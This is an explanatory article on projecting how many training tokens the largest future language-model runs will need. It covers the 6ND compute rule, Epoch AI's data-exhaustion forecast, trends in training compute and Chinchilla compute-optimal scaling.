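# Projecting how many training tokens future language models will need

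## What a forecast of token demand consists of

A forecast of token demand is an estimate of how much text the largest training runs of coming years will use, counted in tokens, which are pieces of text slightly shorter than a word. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly on text from the public web, and people wrote most of that text. Training datasets have grown from one generation of models to the next, while the stock of public text grows slowly. Forecasters compare estimates of demand and stock to project the year in which public human text would run out.

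The standard work comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the future course of AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected the size of training datasets by two methods and compared both projections with the stock of available text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) redid the analysis under the same title with a much larger estimate of the stock, and their median date for running out is 2028.

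### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer divides the text into these units. Villalobos and colleagues ran three tokenizers over 1,000 random web pages and got averages of 621 to 653 tokens per page, or 4.2 to 4.4 characters per token. A word in that sample, with its space, takes up about 5.5 characters, so a token is roughly 0.8 words. The ratio varies with the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a web dataset of 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token, and computer code has fewer characters per token than English prose. Differences of this size matter little in a forecast whose other inputs are uncertain by factors of three or more.

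Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. During training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and an algorithm then changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Loss measures how bad the predictions are, so a lower loss is better. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, for the correct token.

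Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as parameters, training tokens and computation increase, following a simple formula called a scaling law. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. The division that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. They then tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Most later forecasts start from its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

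### Training compute and the 6ND rule

Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which the host of AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) explains as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. Training compute measures the amount of work done, not the computer's speed.

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, a short rule connects compute with the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D):

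C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers at Google DeepMind, derives the number of operations a language model performs per token. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters. For one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token for a model with N parameters. This computation, called the forward pass, produces the prediction.

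The "backward pass" works out how the parameters should change. It needs two multiplications for each matrix, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the matrix's parameters. The other calculates how the loss would respond to a change in the matrix's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. Together they take 4N FLOP per token, and the forward pass brings the total to 6N. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

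The rule is a good approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations individually for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Epoch AI examined the ratio of backward to forward operations both on paper and with a profiler, which records what the chip computes. The ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1, but it is close to 2:1 in deep networks that process many examples at once, a category that includes every large language model.

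The main thing the rule leaves out is attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute per token as passages get longer. By the textbook chapter's formula, in a model with an internal width of about 8,000, attention would add an eighth to training compute for passages of 8,000 tokens. It would take as much compute as everything else only when passages reached about 64,000 tokens.

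In the 6ND rule, D counts every token the model processes, so training on the same text twice takes twice as much compute. Dataset size usually means the number of distinct tokens, which is how Epoch's database of AI systems records it, according to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026). The two numbers are equal when developers make a single pass through their data, but real runs often repeat some sources and use only part of others. Chinchilla's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only 13% of the available code.

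### What counts as demand

A forecast of token demand estimates the dataset size of the largest training run in a given year. The exhaustion date is the year in which that size reaches the supply of tokens.

Token demand, in the sense of this forecast, is the size of the largest dataset used to train a single model, not the total across all models. Training doesn't use up text the way burning uses up oil, so two companies can train on the same web pages, and one company can train on them again next year. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) lists the training tokens of six large models of the period, from GPT-3 to Chinchilla, which total about 2.7 trillion. Demand was 1.4 trillion, the figure for Chinchilla alone, because the other five could have used the same text. The 400-odd smaller models trained for the paper's experiments don't add to demand, and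 neither do the tokens that models process and produce when people use them.

Exhaustion affects only the developers with the largest training runs, who can no longer enlarge their datasets with public human text they have not already used. The text remains available, and anyone training a smaller model still has plenty.

The same definition also affects supply, because text counts only if a single developer can obtain it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion). They leave this text out of their main estimate, partly because of privacy and quality concerns, and partly because it is split among competing companies and unlikely to end up in one training run.

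### Two ways to project dataset size

A compute-based projection begins with a forecast of the training compute of the largest future runs. The 6ND rule converts that compute into the product of parameters and tokens, and a scaling law gives the ratio between them, so the forecaster can solve for the number of tokens. Some developers train a smaller model on more text than the compute-optimal ratio calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards, and the forecaster can add a factor for this overtraining. The method respects a real constraint, since nobody can train on more text than their chips can process, but an error in the compute forecast or the scaling law carries over into the token estimate.

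A historical projection uses only the dataset sizes of past models. The forecaster fits a growth rate to them and extends the trend from the largest dataset so far. Villalobos and colleagues did this in 2022, with a growth rate of more than 50% a year for language, but called the method naive because it assumes that past growth will continue however much the extra computation costs. The method also assumes that developers will keep the training practices of the years it draws on. Three of the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' list, from three different developers, used 300 billion tokens each, although the largest had 60% more parameters than the smallest. Developers at the time were putting extra compute mainly into larger models, a practice that the Chinchilla results later gave them a reason to stop.

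In outline:

- **Compute-based projection:** compute forecast → tokens-per-parameter ratio → tokens
- **Historical projection:** past dataset sizes → growth rate → tokens

### Epoch AI's estimate

On the supply side, the 2024 analysis estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, or some 240 trillion words. This estimate excludes text of too low a quality and counts useful repetition. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. A demand forecast can take the stock as given. Because datasets grow exponentially, uncertainty about the stock changes the date of exhaustion less than one might expect. If the largest dataset doubles every year, a stock three times as large postpones exhaustion by only about 1.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues similarly find that including closed platforms and messaging apps could raise the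 total to 3 quadrillion tokens but would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half.

The growth rate of demand deserves more attention because it can shift the forecast date by years. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the effective stock. As a rounded illustration, a dataset that starts at that size and doubles every year reaches 300 trillion tokens in a little over four years, around 2028. One that grows by 50% a year takes more than seven years, until about 2031.

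Epoch's published forecast combines the two projections with equal weight. The median year in which the largest dataset reaches the effective stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The forecast assumes that existing trends in dataset growth continue and that developers train compute-optimally. Fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027. In 2022, Epoch had expected high-quality language data to run out before 2026. The newer forecast is later mainly because its estimate of the stock is larger, after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text can substitute for books and papers and that models can benefit from seeing the same text several times.

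Other researchers now use the forecast as a premise. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) defines a ratio of available text to the amount that compute-optimal training would require, and describes the largest runs as moving into a "data-bound" regime, where the ratio is below one. It cites the 2024 paper for the claim that public text is nearly exhausted, so it shows the forecast's influence more than it provides independent support.

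Epoch estimates that a compute-optimal run using the whole effective stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and it expected developers to reach that level in 2028. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10²⁷ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model. The run in Epoch's median scenario would need roughly fifty times as much compute.

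## Forecasting the compute of the largest training runs

A compute-based projection starts with the training compute of the largest run in each future year. Forecasters can estimate this from the number of chips a run uses, their speed and the length of the run. They can also fit a growth rate to past runs and extend it, usually capping it at what developers can afford. The first method shows where past growth came from and which parts of it could stop, so it is a useful check on the second.

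### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

The training compute of a run is the product of four numbers:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can in theory perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that goes into training the model. It is always below one, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

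According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days and used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision Meta used. At full speed, the cluster would have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time (16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 6.2 million seconds), so utilisation was around 40%. The 6ND rule gives nearly the same compute, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

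Epoch AI also measured how fast each factor has grown since 2018 among the models with the most training compute. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53 and chip speed by 1.41. Utilisation seems to have grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had an estimate, so Epoch left it out. The other three factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly for training compute. The two differ because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.

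On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The contribution from longer runs is the least secure, for reasons given below.

### How fast training compute has grown

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the deep learning era began around 2010, which is fourfold growth a year. Before that, it had doubled roughly every 20 months, or grown about 1.5 times a year.

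In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. The result depends on which models one counts. A model is "notable" if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important or has many users.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
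| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, after a slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The training compute of notable language models as a whole grew even faster, by 9.5 times a year from 2017. Epoch attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds around 2020, so the rate would be a poor guide to future growth. Epoch recommended four to five times a year as a summary, and it currently estimates that the compute of frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

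The interval is narrow for a growth rate, but the differences compound. After four years, sixfold annual growth produces runs about five times as large as fourfold growth does.

To test its growth rate of four to five times a year, Epoch extrapolated from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. This gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4–8 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch's estimates for those two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The match is good, but the test is easy because the growth rate is based on data that include the years being tested. Epoch also calculated growth rates using only data from before GPT-3, and found 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the largest ones. Those rates give 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for December 2023, which differ by a factor of about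 16. A forecaster in 2020 who used the trend among the largest models would have overestimated Gemini Ultra's compute about sixfold.

More recent models suggest growth at the lower end of Epoch's range, or below it. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew by an average of 4.3 times a year. If OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took close to 10²⁷ FLOP, as the New York Times figures suggest, the average from GPT-3 to autumn 2026 is about 3.6. Both averages are rough, because they compare only two endpoints and rely on outside estimates.

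### The projection behind the 2024 data forecast

Villalobos and colleagues took their compute forecast from 2022 work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. Besiroglu's team started from the growth in compute between 2010 and 2022 and estimated how long such growth could outpace Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper and faster chips. They capped spending at 1% of world product, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year.

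The cap matters because cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so spending has to triple every year for compute to quadruple. No category of spending can do that for long in a world economy that grows by a few percent a year. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and the yearly growth of compute falls from a factor of four to about 1.4, so the projected curve is steep at first and flatter later.

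Measured costs have grown a little more slowly than this arithmetic implies. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). They spread the price of the chips over their useful life and assigned each run its share.

A cap of 1% of gross world product, or about $1 trillion, is very loose for a single training run. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation takes around 700 million chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 billion at an assumed $2 an hour. With costs growing 2.4 times a year, a run would not reach the cap until about 2034. Epoch's median date for using up public text is 2028, so the cap has little effect on the median. It mainly affects the later part of the forecast, where growth might already have slowed for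 other reasons.

### What is feasible by 2030

A separate Epoch AI study from 2024 looked at physical limits. It asked whether developers could keep increasing training compute about fourfold a year until 2030 and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Such a run would be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. For each possible bottleneck, Epoch estimated the largest run it would allow:

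| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images, audio and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training. A model learns from one batch of text before it moves on to the next, so latency limits how many batches fit into a run of a given length.

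Epoch expects power to be the first constraint on the largest training runs. Training Llama 3.1 405B required about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch expects it to need only about 200 times the power. By 2030, chips should be four times as energy-efficient, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers should double efficiency again, and runs three times as long would spread the same work over more days. Together these changes would cut the power required by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together consumed an average of around 20 gigawatts in 2024.

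A forecast of token demand should exclude the data row. Demand is the amount of text developers would use if they could get it, so a compute forecast that already allows for scarce data would count the shortage twice. The double counting is small here because Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is based mainly on limits to the power supply.

Saying that a training run is feasible is also a weaker claim than saying that it is expected. Epoch points out that runs of this size depend on whether developers will invest hundreds of billions of dollars, which the study mostly does not address. Using 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as the demand for 2030 assumes that they will.

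Hardware has kept pace with the study's projections so far. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's current summary, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. Nine months of training there at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision would use about 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than ten times the estimate for Grok 4, so the largest known training runs used far less compute than a single site could provide.

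By the same calculation, the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Epoch associates with using the whole effective stock of text would take the equivalent of 5.3 million H100s running for nine months. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site of the required size is less than two years away, which fits the 2028 median fairly well. It is much less certain that a developer would reserve the whole site for one run.

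### Reasons to expect slower growth

Training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and it argues that runs of more than about nine months are a mistake. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, but it then has to use older chips and algorithms than if it had started later.

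A simple formula captures the trade-off. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length T that ends on a fixed date is worth

T × e^(−rT)

in effective compute. This is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch's median figures are threefold progress a year in algorithms and 1.35-fold in chips per dollar, or about fourfold combined. That gives r ≈ 1.4 and an optimal run of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's own median.

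On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs stop contributing their factor of 1.4, growth would slow to about 3.6 times a year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. The limit also depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the upper end of Epoch's range, the best length for a run drops below six months.

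Larger training runs would need more chips, and chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute has. In the same collection, Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor of four a year while chip supply grows by 2.5, each generation of runs will take a larger share of the total.

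This can continue for some years because the leading developers still use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025.

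In the article's simple example, the top two developers have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Well before then, their growth would have to fall towards that of the world total, or total production would have to speed up. Speeding up production would be extremely expensive. AI capital spending was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world product. Sustaining fourfold growth from there would mean more than doubling that spending every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

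Besiroglu and colleagues' 1% limit is roughly what the whole industry already spends. Total chip production may be the practical limit on the largest run, and it would take effect years before any single run cost $1 trillion.

Growth in compute need not slow immediately. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first obstacle. Even if spending stayed flat, the world's stock of chips would grow for years, because companies would keep adding newer and better chips to the ones they have.

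The choice of growth rate shifts by about two years the date when runs reach the sizes discussed here. The table starts from 10²⁷ FLOP in autumn 2026, the approximate training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

| Growth per year | Largest run reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Largest run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | early 2029 | early 2030 |
| 4× | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
| 3× | mid-2030 | mid-2031 |
| 2.5× | early 2031 | mid-2032 |

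### Anthropic's disclosure

The starting point of such a table is itself uncertain, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates have typically been too high.

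Two details strengthen the disclosure. Many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, as well as the first.

Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is at least five times the compute of most 2026 Claude models, though Grok 4 is older than all of them. Both figures can be right because they concern different companies, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on McCandlish's remarks. Token demand depends on the largest run, and "most" leaves room for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than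 10²⁶ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a reply to the LessWrong post, although he also lowered his estimate for Anthropic's smaller Opus 4 models, which had been 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Anthropic has little obvious reason to understate the numbers. McCandlish presented them alongside a proposal to regulate large developers' models starting at 10²⁵ FLOP of compute instead of 10²⁶, a change he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

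Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that Epoch's indirect estimates of training compute can be off by up to a factor of 30. Half of the models in the chart she discusses, and nearly all the leading models of the past year, have no estimate. Estimates of recent growth in frontier training compute therefore rely heavily on a few uncertain data points.

Outside estimates of training compute are probably least accurate for recent models, because they rely on indirect evidence, whereas OpenAI published the size and training data of GPT-3 in 2020. Overestimating every model by the same factor would change the level of the trend but not its growth rate, while overestimating only recent models would make growth look too fast. If Grok 4 used a fifth of the compute in Epoch's estimate, average growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 would be 3.1 times a year instead of 4.3. An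 error in compute leads to a smaller error in token demand, since the number of tokens grows only with about the square root of compute.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Only part of training compute requires human text. Pretraining, the first stage, uses a large amount of it to teach a model to predict the next token. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, developers give the model tasks such as mathematics problems or programming assignments, score its attempts, and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model generates most of the tokens in this stage, so developers need problems and ways to check the answers, but not trillions more words from the web.

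The 6ND rule and the scaling laws from the previous section describe pretraining. A forecaster who applies them to total training compute will overestimate the number of tokens if a substantial part of that compute went to reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its preferred estimate of past growth in training compute because they distorted the trend. Google DeepMind built both systems to play the board game Go, and they used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimate of frontier growth after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Language models that train partly on their own attempts at problems raise the same difficulty, but a forecaster cannot exclude them because they are the models being forecast.

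There is little public evidence on how developers divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 in 2025 as being at pretraining scale, which suggests that the two stages used similar amounts of compute. If Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 was split equally, pretraining, the stage relevant to text, used 2.5 × 10²⁶. With the same split, a Claude model trained with a total of 10²⁶ FLOP would have used 5 × 10²⁵ for pretraining, about as much as Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra in 2023. Anthropic may divide its compute quite differently.

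A shift towards reinforcement learning slows the growth of pretraining compute while the shift is under way. If total compute quadruples every year and the pretraining share falls from nearly 100% to 50% over two years, pretraining compute grows 2.8 times a year. Once the share settles, pretraining compute again grows as fast as the total. If total compute keeps quadrupling each year, a one-time halving of the share delays any given level of pretraining compute by only six months. A share that keeps falling would affect the forecast much more.

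Company-wide figures are even less suitable for measuring pretraining. They include compute for serving customers and smaller experiments, neither of which adds to token demand. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the $2 per H100-hour assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that bill. Anthropic could multiply its total compute many times over without training on more text, or enlarge its biggest run severalfold without changing the total much.

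More direct figures are starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, one of its three metrics, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. To be useful for a token forecast, these reports would need to give the pretraining compute of the largest run separately.

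*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs can hardly explain this. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by a fixed amount, and compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow more than 10,000-fold a year. Better algorithms or training data more like the test set are likelier explanations, so the faster fall in loss is not good evidence that growth in pretraining compute has accelerated.

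## Converting compute into tokens with a compute-optimal ratio

A compute budget alone does not determine how many tokens a developer will need. By the 6ND rule, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or one with 280 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. To get a single number, forecasters assume developers choose the compute-optimal split. Finding that split requires a formula for how loss depends on parameters and tokens.

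### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as in the 6ND rule. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and it would remain even if training were perfect. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. With an exponent of 0.35, multiplying the parameters or tokens by ten cuts the corresponding term by 55%.

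The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published don't fit their own data well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding in the published exponents had added to the error. Its estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

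These constants show why Chinchilla did better than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that took about the same compute:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited parameters, A/N^α | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited text, B/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, including E | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little text. Chinchilla lost a little by being smaller and gained more from the extra tokens.

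### Finding the best split

For a fixed compute budget C, the 6ND rule gives N = C/(6D). Substituting this into the loss formula leaves D as the only unknown:

L(D) = E + A × (6D/C)^α + B/D^β

As D increases, the last term falls, but the middle term rises because the model has to be smaller. Loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out, so the next step is to set the derivative with respect to D to zero:

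αA × (6/C)^α × D^(α−1) = βB × D^(−β−1)

Multiplying both sides by D and substituting N back in gives a simpler condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the optimum, a 1% increase in tokens lowers the data term of the loss by as much as the matching cut in parameters raises the parameter term. For Chinchilla, both sides of the equation are about 0.028, so it was close to the optimum. For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.048, so a smaller model trained on more text with the same compute would have had a lower loss.

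Solving for D gives the compute-optimal number of tokens:

D = (βB/αA)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

Everything except C is constant, so D grows in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)) and N in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). The ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, is therefore proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

If α equals β, that last exponent is zero, so the best ratio is the same for every budget, and tokens and parameters both grow with the square root of compute. The estimates of 0.348 and 0.366 each have a standard error of 0.02, so they are compatible with equal exponents, although other fits give somewhat different values.

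With a constant ratio r, N is D/r, and the 6ND rule becomes C = 6D²/r. Solving for D with r = 20 gives

D = √(20C/6)

This is Equation 3 in the 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues, who write D and C as functions of the year, where C is the training compute of that year's largest run. They give a probability distribution only for C and treat the ratio of 20 as exact, so the uncertainty range of their compute-based projection leaves out any doubt about the ratio. If the right ratio were 10 or 40, the token estimate would change by a factor of 1.4.

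### Where the 20 comes from

The algebra shows when the ratio is constant, but its value has to come from experiments. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for the loss formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from two other methods in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, neither of which uses the loss formula.

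In one method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time. They recorded the loss throughout training, found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted a trend to those models. The trend gives 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for every model size they list, from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters.

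In one experiment, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes with each. Small models had a high loss because they had too few parameters, and large ones because the budget ran out after too few tokens. The best size for each budget was at the lowest point on the curve of loss against model size.

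The corrected loss formula agrees with both methods, so 20 tokens per parameter is a fairly reliable ratio for models of that period. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15% from those calculated from the models' dimensions, but that the best ratio is about 20 with either set.

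However, developers have little reason to hit the ratio exactly. With the corrected constants, doubling Chinchilla's ratio to 40 at the same compute raises the predicted loss by only about 0.0015, so a developer who prefers a smaller model for other reasons would give up very little by training one.

### What the conversion assumes

Equation 3 applies to dense models. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so both the 6 and the 20 need adjustment.

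It also assumes a single pass over fresh text. All the training runs used to fit the loss formula made less than one full pass through their data, and the formula has no term for repetition. Villalobos and colleagues instead count useful repetition in the effective stock. This is slightly inconsistent, because a repeated token takes as much compute as a new one but improves the model less. A run that relied on repetition to use the whole effective stock would therefore need more compute than Equation 3 implies.

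The calculation doesn't include the cost of running the finished model, although that cost gives developers a reason to overtrain. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, the company followed Hoffmann and colleagues' approach when choosing the number of tokens for its largest Gemini models, but trained the smaller ones on significantly more to get better performance for a given running cost. Since demand depends on the largest run, this is some support for using a compute-optimal ratio, at least for Google in 2023.

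The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from a particular mix of web pages, books, news and code. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a filtered web dataset and on code alone, and found that the optimal number of tokens grew with compute to the power of 0.50 and 0.47, respectively. Tokens therefore seem to grow with roughly the square root of compute for different kinds of text. The ratio itself may vary with data quality, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Bi and colleagues that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data. If developers keep getting better at filtering, a fixed ratio of 20 could overestimate demand.

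All of this also has to hold far outside the range of the experiments. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists maximums of 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens for the reconstructed runs. Chinchilla was a successful test at about four times that many tokens, but a run that used up the effective stock would need around 1,300 times the 318 billion.

### Converting compute into tokens

Multiplying 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 20 gives 10²⁷, dividing by 6 gives 1.67 × 10²⁶, and taking the square root gives 1.29 × 10¹³, or about 13 trillion tokens. The number of parameters is a twentieth of that, about 650 billion.

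| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Parameters | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 13 trillion | 0.65 trillion | Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra |
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 0.9 trillion | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 2.0 trillion | Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 trillion | 6.5 trillion | Ten times Grok 4 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 20 trillion | Epoch's figure for using the whole effective stock |

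The compute in the first column should be pretraining compute. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, its pretraining run would need 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion.

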